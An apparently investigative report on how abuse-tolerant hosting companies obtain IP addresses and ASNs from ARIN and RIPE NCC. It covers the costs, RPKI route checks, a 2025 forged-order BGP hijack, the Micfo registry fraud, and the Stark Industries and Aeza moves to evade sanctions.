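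BGP announcements are public, so anyone can check whether the network behind a section 4.10 block also announces IPv6. Leasing is harder to detect, because a network may have a legitimate reason for letting another company announce its prefix. Radcliffe's team may catch misuse when it reviews requests for additional section 4.10 space, but a holder who never asks for more than one /24 wouldn't face that review.

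### The regional-use rule

To get an Org ID from ARIN, a company only has to be legally formed in ARIN's region. To use ARIN's numbers outside the region, it must meet the stricter rules in section 9 of the policy manual, which require "a real and substantial connection" with the region and state that incorporation alone is not enough to prove one. A company can point to staff, assets, premises where it actually does business, and local customers or investors, and ARIN decides how much weight each deserves. The company must also already use numbers of the same type in the region. The minimum is a /22 for IPv4, a /44 for IPv6, and, for ASNs, one that is active on a router or connection there.

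The manual applies these conditions to companies that cite use abroad to justify getting more numbers. But a first ASN and a first /24 need no justification, so a newcomer can get both before anyone at ARIN weighs its connection with the region. If it then announces its only /24 from Frankfurt, it can't meet the IPv4 minimum, which is four times the size of that block.

Radcliffe's team receives roughly 175 Org ID requests a year from companies that say they are expanding into the region. If the 30% that Radcliffe found announcing ARIN's numbers elsewhere within 60 days applied to all of them, about 50 companies a year would do so, though some of the 175 abandon their requests and never receive any numbers.

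Most of these companies may simply want addresses. For a European host that needs a /24, ARIN's waiting list can be cheaper than RIPE NCC's, and announcing the block from Europe harms only the applicants behind the host in the queue. But ARIN can see where a newcomer uses its numbers only after issuing them.

### Buying or leasing a /24

A company that doesn't want to queue for IPv4 addresses from ARIN can buy them from another holder. ARIN must approve each transfer and requires the buyer to sign the same contract as any other customer, so the buyer goes through the Org ID checks too. An organisation with no IPv4 addresses from ARIN can buy a /24 without showing need. To buy a larger block, it must document that it will use at least half of the addresses within 24 months. The seller generally can't have received addresses in the previous 12 months, which discourages people from collecting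 cheap addresses to resell.

A company can also acquire another company along with its addresses. ARIN then asks for evidence of the acquisition and a signed agreement, but doesn't assess whether the new owner needs the numbers.

A /24 cost roughly $6,200 in October 2026, down from just over $7,500 a year earlier by IPv4.Global's figures. Prices fell in the first half of 2026 and have since partly recovered. Small blocks still cost more per address than large ones, according to CircleID's *September 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026).

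Leasing usually takes less paperwork. The company contracts with the address holder or a broker, who decides how closely to check it. ARIN requires a provider that passes on a /24 to register the customer's name within seven days, and to add contact details if another network will announce the block. For a fuller record, the customer must already be in ARIN's database with a working contact, so it still faces the Org ID check. If a careless or complicit lessor leaves the old record unchanged, only the BGP announcement shows that somebody else is using the addresses.

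### What the one-person company would pay

The table assumes that the company wants an ASN, an IPv6 block and a /24 for its customers, and that a new RIPE NCC member joins at the beginning of the year. It uses the 2026 fees from ARIN's *Fee Schedule* and the charging scheme published by RIPE NCC (2025). It leaves out the cost of forming the company, the equipment and the connection.

| Route | First-year cost | Wait for the ASN and IPv6 | Wait for the /24 |
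|---|---|---|---|
| ARIN, waiting list | $325 | One to two weeks | Perhaps nine months to two years |
| ARIN, leased /24 | About $2,140 | One to two weeks | Days, once a lessor agrees |
| ARIN, bought /24 | About $6,710 | One to two weeks | As long as the sale and transfer take |
| RIPE NCC through a sponsor, leased /24 | About €200 plus $1,810 | One to two weeks | Days, once a lessor agrees |
| RIPE NCC membership, waiting list | €2,800 | One to two weeks | About 15 months or more |
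| RIPE NCC membership, bought /24 | €2,800 plus about $6,200 | One to two weeks | As long as the sale and transfer take |

The $325 at ARIN consists of $50 for the Org ID and $275 for the smallest annual plan, which covers up to three ASNs, a /24 and an IPv6 /40. The company has to ask for the /40, because the standard /32 would put it in a $1,100 plan. A /24 from the waiting list adds no further charge, while buying one adds the purchase price and a $187.50 processing fee.

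ARIN responds to an Org ID request within two business days and typically reviews a request for numbers within another two. It then issues the numbers within two business days of receiving the signed agreement and the fee. A smooth application could be finished in little more than a week, though a video call would make it longer.

A sponsor pays RIPE NCC €50 a year for the ASN and €75 for the IPv6 block, and adds its own margin. Scaleblade, one such sponsor, set its ASN price at £65 a year when RIPE NCC introduced the €50 fee. If the margin on the IPv6 block is similar, the two together come to about €200 a year. CISA estimates that a new ASN takes two to five business days, so the sponsor's paperwork would probably take up most of the waiting time.

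Full membership costs €1,800 a year plus €1,000 to join. RIPE NCC charges new members only for the quarters that remain in the year, so a company that joined in November 2026 would first pay €1,450. RIPE NCC opens the account only after it receives the signed agreement and the payment. A company that joined in January 2026 and waited 15 months for its /24 would also have to pay for 2027, for a total of about €4,700 before it received any IPv4 addresses from the registry.

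The cheapest legitimate way to get all three is therefore ARIN's waiting list, for a company that is formed in the region and actually runs its network there. This would cost about $614 over two years, including the 5% increase that ARIN (2026) has approved for 2027. For a European company in a hurry, the cheapest option is a sponsor and a leased /24. Everything could be ready within two weeks for about €200 up front plus about $150 for the first month's rent.

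Small holders will pay somewhat more in 2027. ARIN (2026) has reminded its smallest customers that a waiver letting them hold an IPv6 /36 without moving up a plan ends on 31 December 2026, so they will either pay for the next plan or look for another option. At RIPE NCC, the board recommended basing fees on how many addresses a member held. A member with one /24 would have paid €648 a year and the largest holders €39,864 (Haytink, *RIPE NCC Charging Scheme 2027*, 2026). Members adopted the other option, a single fee of €1,894 for each LIR account with the first ASN included (RIPE NCC, *General Meeting May 2026 Results*, 2026).

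A one-person host will therefore pay the same annual fee as a national telecoms company. That may push some small operators towards sponsors, who decide for themselves how much to learn about their customers. But none of these sums would keep out a host with paying customers, and someone on a modest salary could afford the cheapest routes.

### Equipment, connection and route records

The company now has numbers that nobody can reach. It needs a router, servers and somewhere to put them, usually a rack in a data centre. Some providers rent out virtual servers that can run BGP, so the company doesn't have to buy equipment. No registry takes part in these contracts. Data centres and server providers set their own rules about customers, and some ask for very little. A shell company was enough for Arnold's defunct host.

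Next, the company orders a connection from an upstream provider and tells the provider its ASN and the prefixes it will announce. A careful provider looks both up in the registry's records, configures its routers to accept only those prefixes from this customer, and then opens the BGP session. The provider then passes the customer's announcements on to the rest of the internet.

If the company holds the addresses, the registry shows its name next to them, and the provider can compare that with the name on the order. If the company leases them, the record may show the lessor. In such cases, providers have traditionally accepted a letter of authorisation from the address holder that permits the customer's network to announce the prefix.

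They can also check an internet routing registry, a database of records that pair a prefix with the ASN allowed to announce it. Many providers build their filters automatically from these records. Some of these databases belong to the regional registries, which can tie a record to the address holder's account. Others belong to third parties, and Radcliffe lists unauthorised or fraudulent entries in them among the threats to ARIN.

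### Signed route authorisations

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) replaces an entry typed into a database with one that the address holder has signed. The registry gives each holder a digital certificate for its numbers. The holder uses it to sign a route origin authorisation (ROA), which names a prefix, the ASN that may announce it, and the smallest piece of the prefix that this ASN may announce separately, given as a maximum length. For the example company, the ROA would name 203.0.113.0/24, ASN 64500 and a maximum length of 24.

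Other networks can compare every announcement with the published ROAs. If 64500 announces the /24, the route is valid. If 64510 claims to be the origin of the same /24, the route is invalid, and a network that applies the check will normally drop it. If nobody has signed an ROA for the prefix, the result is "not found" and the network accepts the route anyway. Job Snijders explained in a comment on APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) that this is because networks that required ROAs could no longer reach anything if a registry's mistake made all the ROAs disappear.

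In July 2026 RIPE NCC reported that ROAs covered 76% of IPv4 address space and 45% of IPv6 space. The lessor of an address block has to sign the ROA, since the certificate belongs to the registered holder. So the lessor at least knows which ASN will use the addresses, and can cancel the authorisation if it wants to drop the customer.

An ROA shows that whoever controls the addresses has agreed to the announcement, but it relies on the registry's identity check to establish who that is. An abuse-tolerant host with its own addresses can sign a valid ROA, and RPKI will then protect its routes from hijackers as well as it protects any other network's.

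The check also covers only the origin, the last ASN in the list that travels with a route. A forger can pass it by putting the right ASN at the end of the list, since an ROA doesn't show which providers that ASN uses. A newer kind of record, the autonomous system provider authorisation (ASPA), lists those providers. The example company would sign one naming 64501 and 64502 as its only providers, and networks that check it could reject a route that appeared to reach 64500 through anyone else. This works only where routers support the check and operators have turned it on.

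### The forged order of July 2025

A case from July 2025 shows what can happen when the upstream provider doesn't check its customer. A user complained to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, about e-mail that never arrived. The cause was another network announcing some of LACNIC's own addresses. It did this three times in four days, for 20, 15 and 5 minutes. The announcements named LACNIC's ASN as the origin, so they didn't show up as invalid.

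The route ran through the ASN of a small Indonesian internet provider. That ASN had appeared in similar incidents involving addresses from four of the five regional registries, which made the provider look guilty. LACNIC took the matter to APNIC, and APNIC asked Indonesia's national registry to investigate.

The small provider, which bought its connection from a local network, was a victim. *RPKI vs Social Engineering Attack* (Sanjaya and Martinez, 2026) describes how an impostor ordered a connection from a multinational provider, using the small company's letterhead and a domain name resembling the real one. The multinational opened the BGP session without confirming who was asking or who owned the domain. The impostor could then use the small company's ASN to pass on short bursts of false announcements. The multinational closed the connection after the real holder reported it, and the speakers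 who presented the case apologised publicly to the small company, which they had first suspected.

The impostor did not have to pass a registry's due diligence because its victim had done so years before. The multinational relied on that result without checking that it was dealing with the same company. The registry's records were correct throughout and listed contacts the multinational could have called.

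APNIC recommends that providers make that call, compare orders with registry records, check the age of a customer's domain name, and stop accepting letters of authorisation because they are easy to forge. ASPA would also have made the attack much harder, since the small company could have named its local network as its only provider.

The case involved about 40 minutes of false announcements and one careless order, so it can't show how often upstream providers make this mistake. But a provider's check on a new customer can clearly be much weaker than the registry's, even though the provider is the one connecting the network. A phone call to the registered contact would probably have exposed the impostor. It would be much less useful against a shell company that had registered its own ASN, because whoever placed the order would also answer the phone.

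## Invented companies: the Micfo fraud against ARIN

Amir Golestan, who ran a hosting company called Micfo in Charleston, South Carolina, invented companies and got ARIN to register them, whereas the impostor in the Indonesian case used a real company's registration. From 2014 Golestan used the invented companies to collect about 750,000 IPv4 addresses, and ARIN didn't uncover the scheme until late 2018. The arbitration, trial and appeal that followed left an unusually detailed public record of how he deceived the registry.

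### The Channel Partners

Micfo got its first addresses from ARIN lawfully. ARIN still had IPv4 addresses to give out, but an organisation that wanted more had to show that it needed them. Micfo eventually stopped qualifying for more, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, in *Charleston County Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison*. Golestan then created what he called Channel Partners and presented them to ARIN as separate hosting businesses that each needed their own addresses.

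For the Channel Partners, Golestan used shelf companies, which are formed and then left idle for years so that a buyer can have a company with some history. In ARIN's *Micfo’s Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison*, its lawyers called the Channel Partners "legally registered but non-existent". Golestan gave them websites, employees and officers. The Register's *Bloke accused of conning ARIN out of 750,000 IPv4 addresses* names some of the officers listed in the indictment, including Yong Wook-Kwan, Ahmad Al Bandi and Brian Sherman, none of whom existed. Golestan admitted to The Wall Street Journal (2021) that he had invented ten chief executives for ten shell companies, but called this a "victimless" use of pseudonyms and insisted he had broken no law.

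ARIN required notarised documents for allocations and transfers. A notary confirms that the person signing is who they claim to be, which should prevent anyone from signing as an invented officer. But one of Micfo's employees was a notary, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that she testified Golestan had told her to certify documents she knew to be false.

The Channel Partners could help Golestan with Spamhaus as well as with ARIN. By 2013 Spamhaus had noticed a number of Micfo's customers, and it soon began blocking Micfo's address ranges. A blocklist that targets one company's addresses will miss those held by its supposed competitors. Golestan told KrebsOnSecurity in 2020 that he had needed the companies to keep organisations like Spamhaus from interfering with his business.

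### Counting the companies and the addresses

The number of companies ranges from nine to eleven, depending on the source. Nine brought the arbitration against ARIN, and the American Arbitration Association's *Interim Award of Arbitrator* (2019) names them all. The indictment's list of address blocks adds a tenth, Queen Systems, and prosecutors also spoke of ten at the trial. ARIN counted eleven shelf companies. The eleventh is probably Cloudiac, which The Register mentions but which appears on neither list.

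The Federal Public Defender's Office's *Appendix to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) reproduces a forfeiture order in which a court copied the indictment's list of address blocks. The list contains 42 blocks with 397,312 addresses in total. OppoBox held almost half of the addresses, 196,608, and Telentia held 65,536. Five other companies (Contina, Univera Network, Fiber Galaxy, Queen Systems and Fairway Network) each held one /19 and one /20. Block sizes are always powers of two, so a couple of honest small hosts could easily hold the same pair. Five companies with the same pair would justify a closer look, but an analyst would see the pattern only by comparing their records.

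The list is incomplete. The indictment put the total at about 757,760 addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, in *Charleston Man and Business Indicted in Federal Court in Over $9M Fraud* (2019). ARIN usually gives 735,000. The federal appeals court that reviewed the case gave 1.3 million for Micfo and the Channel Partners together, which may include addresses Micfo obtained honestly. The indictment's figure is the safest because it comes from the charges Golestan pleaded guilty to.

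Prosecutors valued the 757,760 addresses at between $9,850,880 and $14,397,440, based on the prices of $13 and $19 per address in two of Golestan's own deals. By comparison, ARIN charged a few hundred dollars for a block and a few hundred more each year, according to The Register.

### Where the addresses went

Micfo used many of the addresses in its own business. After Spamhaus started blocking it, Micfo turned mainly to companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their customers' IP addresses. Golestan claimed that Micfo had at one point brokered about 40% of the addresses used by the largest VPN providers, though he had reason to make Micfo sound important. Federal investigators wrote in subpoena documents that a huge amount of untraceable traffic had passed through Micfo's servers, some of it criminal, but they did not allege that Golestan knew about the crimes.

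Many of Micfo's blocks had also been resold to spammers shortly before the dispute with ARIN came to court in December 2018, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). CyberScoop's *Cloud company CEO accused of orchestrating million-dollar IP fraud scheme* reported that many of the addresses later appeared on Spamhaus's blocklist. It credited KrebsOnSecurity with making the connection first, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

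Golestan also sold addresses outright, through a broker, in 2017 and 2018. In the first sale described in the indictment, a buyer paid $13 each for 65,536 addresses. The indictment gives the total as $851,896, but the correct product is $851,968, so two digits were apparently swapped. The second sale was for another 65,536 addresses, at about $1 million. In the third, Golestan agreed to sell 327,680 addresses at $19 each, or about $6.2 million, but ARIN blocked the transfer while the money was in escrow.

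The first two sales brought in less than $1.9 million. But the forfeiture order puts the proceeds of completed sales at $3,375,104, so Golestan must have made other sales worth about $1.5 million.

### A mistake in a transfer request

The scheme had been running for more than four years when ARIN's staff noticed a problem while reviewing transfer requests from Micfo and one of the Channel Partners. ARIN called it "likely a mistake by Mr. Golestan" without saying what the mistake was, and The Register described it as a paperwork error. Analysts looked further, found that the companies were connected, and passed the matter to ARIN's lawyers.

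Outsiders could have found other signs. When CyberScoop looked at the companies' websites in May 2019, several were still online, with similar fonts and offers of managed technology services. Its reporter called the number on each site, and all but one call went to voicemail. Someone answered at Contina and said there had been "issues with the line" for John Lieberman, whom prosecutors say Golestan invented.

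Together these signs suggest a single owner, though none proves much about any one company, since plenty of small firms have a dull website and don't answer the phone. ARIN's analysts had been handling requests one by one, and each Channel Partner looked passable on its own. John Levine, an internet security expert, told KrebsOnSecurity that for a long time ARIN hadn't been very aggressive about checking applications and transfers.

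### Micfo sues first

ARIN asked the Channel Partners for documents and an explanation, and warned that it would revoke the addresses. It offered to let genuine customers move to other addresses first so they would not lose service. On 20 December 2018, Golestan's companies demanded arbitration under their contracts with ARIN. They also asked a federal court in Virginia for an emergency order to stop the revocation and wanted a hearing the next morning, the Friday before Christmas. The judge immediately ruled for ARIN.

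Nobody had used the arbitration clause in ARIN's standard contract before. ARIN counterclaimed that Golestan had obtained the contracts by fraud, and the arbitrator ordered depositions, in which Golestan would have had to answer questions under oath. According to ARIN's *Taking a Hard Line on Fraud* (2019), he announced just before his deposition that he would invoke the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to testify against oneself.

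The two sides settled on 1 May 2019. Five days later the arbitrator found that the contracts were invalid and, even if valid, had been breached. Micfo agreed to pay $350,000 towards ARIN's legal costs. ARIN presented this as a victory in a landmark case. In practical terms it was a victory, but by then nobody was opposing ARIN's motion, and the settlement included no admission of wrongdoing.

ARIN took back about 532,000 addresses that month and announced that it had "successfully required the return of all the addresses". The forfeiture order suggests that some were not returned. Of the 42 blocks that the indictment lists under the Channel Partners, 26, with 159,744 addresses, were among those that ARIN revoked from Micfo's own account in November 2021. Micfo seems to have kept them in its own name for another two and a half years, perhaps because the settlement protected existing customers.

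ARIN also left the sold addresses with their buyers. According to CircleID's *Close to 735K Fraudulently Obtained IP Addresses Have Been Uncovered and Revoked* (2019), ARIN's general counsel said that the addresses were by then registered in other regions, such as those of RIPE NCC and APNIC, and that ARIN had seen no evidence that the buyers knew of the fraud. This was fair to the buyers, but it meant that ARIN could not recover addresses once they had been sold abroad.

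### From the indictment to the appeal

A grand jury indicted Golestan and Micfo on 14 May 2019 on 20 counts of wire fraud, one for each payment the Channel Partners had made to ARIN. The defence first argued that the wire fraud statute covers only money or property and that IP addresses are neither. The district court held that the rights to addresses are property and let the case go ahead.

The trial began on 15 November 2021, before a judge without a jury. John Sweeting of ARIN testified for most of the first day, and seven more prosecution witnesses followed. Golestan's lawyers had promised evidence that the Channel Partners were legally recognised entities, but on the second day they told the judge they couldn't produce it. After a 30-minute break, Golestan pleaded guilty to all 20 counts for himself and for Micfo. There was no plea agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office,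 District of South Carolina, in *Tech Company and CEO Plead Guilty to Twenty Counts of Wire Fraud*. ARIN's outside lawyer, Stephen Ryan, thought the notary's testimony had changed Golestan's mind, especially since Golestan had once sued her to keep her quiet.

In September 2023 Judge Richard Gergel sentenced Golestan to five years in prison and two years of supervised release. He cited the elaborate deception and Golestan's attempts to intimidate employees and other witnesses. Golestan also had to pay ARIN $76,978 for the cost of helping the prosecution and forfeit the sale proceeds and some of the addresses. Micfo got 30 days' probation.

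The appeals court upheld both convictions in August 2025, and Golestan then petitioned the Supreme Court. On appeal, his lawyers relied mainly on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that depriving someone of useful information is not in itself fraud. The appeals judges answered that Golestan had taken the addresses themselves from ARIN. He hadn't repeated his argument that addresses aren't property, so the court did not decide that question, and another defendant could still raise it.

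Almost five years passed between ARIN's discovery and the sentence, about as long as the scheme had lasted. Ryan told KrebsOnSecurity that ARIN keeps a reserve for lawsuits over egregious fraud involving "a substantial number of addresses". Someone who lied to get a single /24 would be unlikely to face a similar response.

### Against today's checks

The fraud depended on false statements to ARIN at nearly every step. Golestan had to claim that invented people existed and ran certain companies, and that these companies were independent and needed addresses. Current checks would be much better at catching the invented people. Brian Sherman, for example, could not have shown photo ID on a video call with ARIN, and a notary on the payroll would no longer be enough.

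But most applicants never get a call. If each of eleven Channel Partners had faced the 2025 rate of about 15%, there would have been about an 83% chance that ARIN called at least one, but on average it would have called fewer than two. Shelf companies with a registered agent's address may attract more attention. Still, an applicant who doesn't want to be seen can abandon the request, and the other companies can carry on unless ARIN connects them. In 2026 ARIN was still investigating groups of organisations that appeared to be under common control.

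RIPE NCC had also admitted some of the same companies as members. *Micfo fraud* (Guilmette, 2019), a post by a security researcher, links to RIPE NCC's membership pages for five of them, including OppoBox and Telentia. RIPE NCC's current check against outside databases would expose an invented director only if the official records named somebody else, or if staff asked for ID.

Changes to the IPv4 waiting list have probably done more than the identity checks to make this fraud pointless. A Channel Partner could once get a /18 (16,384 addresses). Each company is now limited to a /22 (1,024 addresses), so collecting 757,760 addresses would take 740 companies, and the five-year bar on transfers would delay any sale.

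None of this would do much about a real person who agrees to be the director. ARIN's lawyers found the false notarisations useful because they proved an intent to deceive, but an application from a real director might contain nothing false. Golestan had to lie about need because he wanted hundreds of thousands of addresses, and a host that wanted only one ASN and a single /24 would not have to lie about that.

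## Real companies under changing names: Stark Industries, Aeza and other abuse-tolerant hosts

Golestan invented company officers, so ARIN and the prosecutors had false information to find. Abuse-tolerant hosts more often use real companies with real directors and correct papers, and conceal only who is behind them. When one company attracts too much attention, they move the business to another. Arnold reports that shell companies are common among abuse-tolerant hosts of every kind, including those that own their data centres.

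### How a host changes its name

A host of this kind usually starts as an ordinary company in its home country. Its owners then form a second company where registration is quick and cheap, often in the UK and sometimes in Seychelles, to deal with foreign customers and suppliers. Once that company is on blocklists or faces sanctions, a third takes over the business with a new ASN, the old prefixes and a new name for the website.

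Suppose the owner of the example company, which has the prefix 203.0.113.0/24 and ASN 64500, forms another company, which gets ASN 64511. The registry's entry for the prefix should now name the new company. Whoever holds the addresses replaces the ROA with one that permits 64511. The owner then changes a few lines in the router, and distant networks that used to see the list "64501 64500" see "64501 64511". The servers haven't moved, and customers keep the same addresses. A blocklist that contains ASN 64500 no longer catches the host, but a blocklist of prefixes still works until the host changes its addresses too.

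Spamhaus sees a growing number of these shell companies in the UK and the US. Arnold says this is because well-known offshore centres make people suspicious, while a British or American company can pass a superficial check. The UK has since begun to reform its company register.

### Stark Industries

Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, two brothers from Moldova, ran a hosting company called PQ Hosting. On 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Stark Industries Solutions Ltd was registered at a mail-drop address in Covent Garden, London. According to *Hacks and propaganda* (2024), an investigation by the German non-profit newsroom CORRECTIV, Ivan founded the company and Iurie controlled it on paper, but it appeared to be a shell for PQ Hosting. Its cheapest virtual server, in the Netherlands, cost €5.99 a month.

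Ivan Neculiti called Stark a "white label" brand, meaning that resellers could use it to sell PQ Hosting's services. Such arrangements are normal in hosting. But *One Step Ahead*, a study by the US security company Recorded Future, describes Stark mainly as a pass-through that obscured who was doing business. Stark's customers were in effect dealing with PQ Hosting, but outsiders couldn't easily see that.

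Stark soon became a base for NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic to knock them offline, and for the criminal group FIN7. Recorded Future also links Stark and PQ Hosting to state-backed operations from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

Stark reached the rest of the internet mainly through PQ Hosting and MIRhosting, a provider in the Netherlands run by Andrey Nesterenko. When KrebsOnSecurity asked about Stark in May 2024, Nesterenko said it was one client of many and that MIRhosting had received no actionable complaints about it.

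Complaining to the host may not have helped much. PQ Hosting Plus, which later took over Stark's ASN, warned in its RIPE Database entry that it would forward the contents of any abuse e-mail directly to the client. Honest hosts also forward complaints, and this often gets a hacked server repaired. But if the client is the attacker, they learn who has noticed the attack.

### From Stark to WorkTitans

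Stark began moving prefixes to another company before anyone had published news of sanctions. UFO Hosting, a Russian company registered on 18 February 2025, appeared in RIPE NCC's register 23 days later. Stark transferred prefixes to it, most of them on 13 April. By 16 May UFO's ASN was announcing 21 prefixes, and Recorded Future found that all of those UFO held directly had come from Stark. One UFO address was still linked to a machine named "bill-migration-db" under Stark's domain.

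On 8 May the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, citing a leaked EU document, reported that the brothers were about to be on the EU's sanctions list. Five days later a Moldovan company called PQ Hosting Plus S.R.L. appeared in the RIPE Database, and by 16 May it held AS44477, which had been Stark's. Stark's name was therefore no longer on the ASN when the EU announced sanctions against Stark and the two brothers on 20 May.

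GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attack traffic across the internet, says the leak gave the brothers time to prepare. That would explain the moves in May but not the transfers to UFO, which took place 25 days before the leak. Recorded Future thinks Stark may have been expecting sanctions by April. The brothers may also have had another reason to put their Russian business into a Russian company.

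The EU mentioned PQ Hosting several times in its reasons for the sanctions but did not sanction it. KrebsOnSecurity described PQ Hosting as sanctioned, but Recorded Future's list of the designations contains only Stark and the brothers. Recorded Future considers the omission a possible critical gap because it left the parent company free to reorganise.

PQ Hosting announced on 29 May that it had ceased to exist and had handed everything to THE.Hosting, which had new owners and managers. The terms of use on the new website named the Dutch company WorkTitans B.V. as the legal entity. By 24 June that name had disappeared from the site.

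WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm, but its website was vague and its vacancy search didn't work. KrebsOnSecurity obtained the company's incorporation document from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce. Someone using Youssef Zinad's e-mail address had formed WorkTitans in 2019, and its only shareholder was another Dutch company, Fezzy B.V. Fezzy's phone number also led to Zinad. He had an e-mail address at MIRhosting, and Nesterenko had once described him as part of MIRhosting's legal team.

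WorkTitans got its own ASN, AS209847, on 24 June 2025, five weeks after the sanctions. GreyNoise then saw traffic move to it from the old network, AS44477. Activity from AS44477 peaked between 18 August and 15 September, fell sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost ended by 10 November. Activity from AS209847 began to rise on 25 August. The types of malicious behaviour were almost identical before and after the move. Of the 35 VPN services that GreyNoise had seen on the old network, 24 also appeared on the new one, along with nine others.

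### Which moves needed RIPE NCC

Each entry in the RIPE Database lists one or more maintainers, the accounts that can change it. The entries for PQ Hosting Plus and for WorkTitans as an LIR list a maintainer belonging to RIPE NCC, which means RIPE NCC had accepted both companies as members. An earlier entry for WorkTitans, from 28 May, needed no approval. It lists only the host's own maintainer and gives the organisation type as "other".

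| Date | What happened | RIPE NCC's part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2022 | Stark is formed in London | None |
| 13 April 2025 | Most of the prefixes going to UFO Hosting move | Approval, if the registered holder changed |
| 13 May | PQ Hosting Plus appears as an LIR | Accepted it as a member |
| By 16 May | AS44477 passes from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus | Had to approve the change of holder |
| 28 May | WorkTitans gets its first database entry | None |
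| From 29 May | Prefixes begin to appear under WorkTitans | Perhaps none, if PQ Hosting Plus listed it as a customer |
| 23 June | WorkTitans appears as an LIR | Accepted it as a member |
| 24 June | WorkTitans gets AS209847 | Issued the number |

RIPE NCC therefore had at least four occasions to look at the people involved. The first two came before anyone had sanctioned them. A careful employee who read the Moldovan news could have connected PQ Hosting Plus with the brothers, since its contact address was at PQ Hosting's domain. But RIPE NCC's admission rules don't let it refuse a company because its owners may soon be sanctioned, and a registry that acted on leaked drafts of sanctions lists would sometimes punish people who never appeared in the final version.

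The brothers had been under sanctions for 34 days when WorkTitans became a RIPE NCC member. The contact addresses WorkTitans gave RIPE NCC were at the.hosting, and PQ Hosting had publicly said that THE.Hosting was its successor. Anyone who searched for the domain name could have found that announcement and made the connection.

WorkTitans was a properly registered Dutch company with a Dutch shareholder, and neither it nor Zinad was on the EU's list, so checking names against the list would probably have found nothing. Even if RIPE NCC had found the connection, it would have needed evidence that the Neculiti brothers still controlled WorkTitans or benefited from it before deciding whether to admit the company. Dutch criminal investigators, who can search offices and arrest people, took until May 2026 to make their first arrests on that theory.

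RIPE NCC might also have noticed in its own database that a single private e-mail address was behind the maintainers of PQ Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting. Recorded Future found this link and traced the address to a Russian network operator who also ran two LIRs. It concluded that this person had probably helped to create and hand over the registrations. The shared address is good evidence that one person did the paperwork for all three, but weaker evidence of common ownership, because some consultants handle registrations for many unrelated companies.

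WorkTitans's public routing record was also of little help. In the entry for its ASN, the company declared that it would accept every route from ten other networks, including several of the world's largest carriers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the company connected through only one, MIRhosting. It may have planned connections that it never opened. Operators write this part of the record themselves, so other people have to compare it with the routes they actually see.

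Recorded Future argues that hosts with their own LIRs, ASNs and prefixes are especially well placed to change names when RIPE NCC doesn't intervene. The table supports this, because each step left Stark's successors with number resources they controlled. But holding those resources also kept sending the successors back to RIPE NCC, whereas a host that leases everything can change companies without asking a registry.

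### The arrests of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, the Dutch Fiscal Information and Investigation Service (FIOD) arrested two men on suspicion of breaking sanctions law. According to FIOD's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*, "a significant part of the technical infrastructure" had gone to "a newly established Dutch company" around the time of the EU listing. FIOD believes this company was a front for the sanctioned parties. It says the first suspect, aged 57, was the company's director and indirect sole shareholder. The second, aged 39, owned and ran another Dutch company that supplied the internet connection.

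FIOD didn't name the suspects or the companies, but KrebsOnSecurity identified the men as Zinad and Nesterenko, and the companies as WorkTitans and MIRhosting. FIOD's phrase "newly established" is odd for WorkTitans, which was formed in 2019, though FIOD may have meant that the company was new to hosting. Like Golestan's shelf companies, WorkTitans had a history that could help it in a registry check.

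Investigators searched three business premises in Enschede and Almere and two data centres, in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk, and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting told customers that the data on them was lost and unrecoverable.

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant had linked the two companies to attacks on Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025, reporting that the attackers used their networks more than any others. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints before the article. If that is true, it is evidence against large floods of traffic from its network, though servers can also direct an attack whose traffic comes from elsewhere.

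MIRhosting suspended its services to WorkTitans while it investigated. In a statement reported in The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), it said it had supplied only space, power and a connection, and could not see the customer's data. Providers commonly take this position, and it is often reasonable. But if KrebsOnSecurity is right that WorkTitans had no other connection, MIRhosting could have taken it off the internet at any time.

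Nesterenko denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions, and says that WorkTitans received the hardware and customers before the sanctions. The RIPE Database shows that the addresses began to move to WorkTitans nine days after the sanctions, but the hardware and customers could have moved earlier. The timing may matter less than whether the brothers kept control of the business or kept receiving money from it, which an outsider can't learn from a company register or a routing table.

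The criminal investigation disrupted the host in a way the sanctions had not. Sanctions name particular companies and people, so a business can carry on through a company that isn't named, but police can seize servers whatever company name is on the contract. They did so again in October 2026, taking dozens of servers from a data centre in the Dutch province of Limburg. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the host, which police did not name, had allegedly served distributors of child abuse images, attackers and phishing gangs. Police also obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and began looking for them, which they could do even if the host changed its name.

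### Aeza after the US sanctions

Aeza Group was a more openly organised business than Stark. *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the U.S. Treasury's July 2025 sanctions notice, names three owners with a third of the company each. Aeza was headquartered in St Petersburg and had two wholly owned Russian subsidiaries. According to the notice, it hosted ransomware groups, a Russian drug market called BlackSprut, and the operators of Meduza and Lumma, programs that steal passwords and other credentials.

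Aeza also had a British company, Aeza International Ltd. The Treasury says that Aeza used it to lease IP addresses to criminals, including Meduza's operators. The arrangement could be useful without hiding the owners, because a British supplier or another network that looked only at this company would have seen a local business with the same name as its parent.

Russian police had already arrested two of the owners over BlackSprut, and the third was running the company in their absence. A registry that asked Aeza for its beneficial owners might therefore have received a truthful answer. To act on it, the registry would have needed to know who those people were and have a rule that allowed it to refuse them.

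US sanctions also cover any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least 50%, even if the company isn't on the list. The rule would therefore cover a new company formed by the same three men with the shares divided as before. It is harder to apply when somebody else holds the shares on paper.

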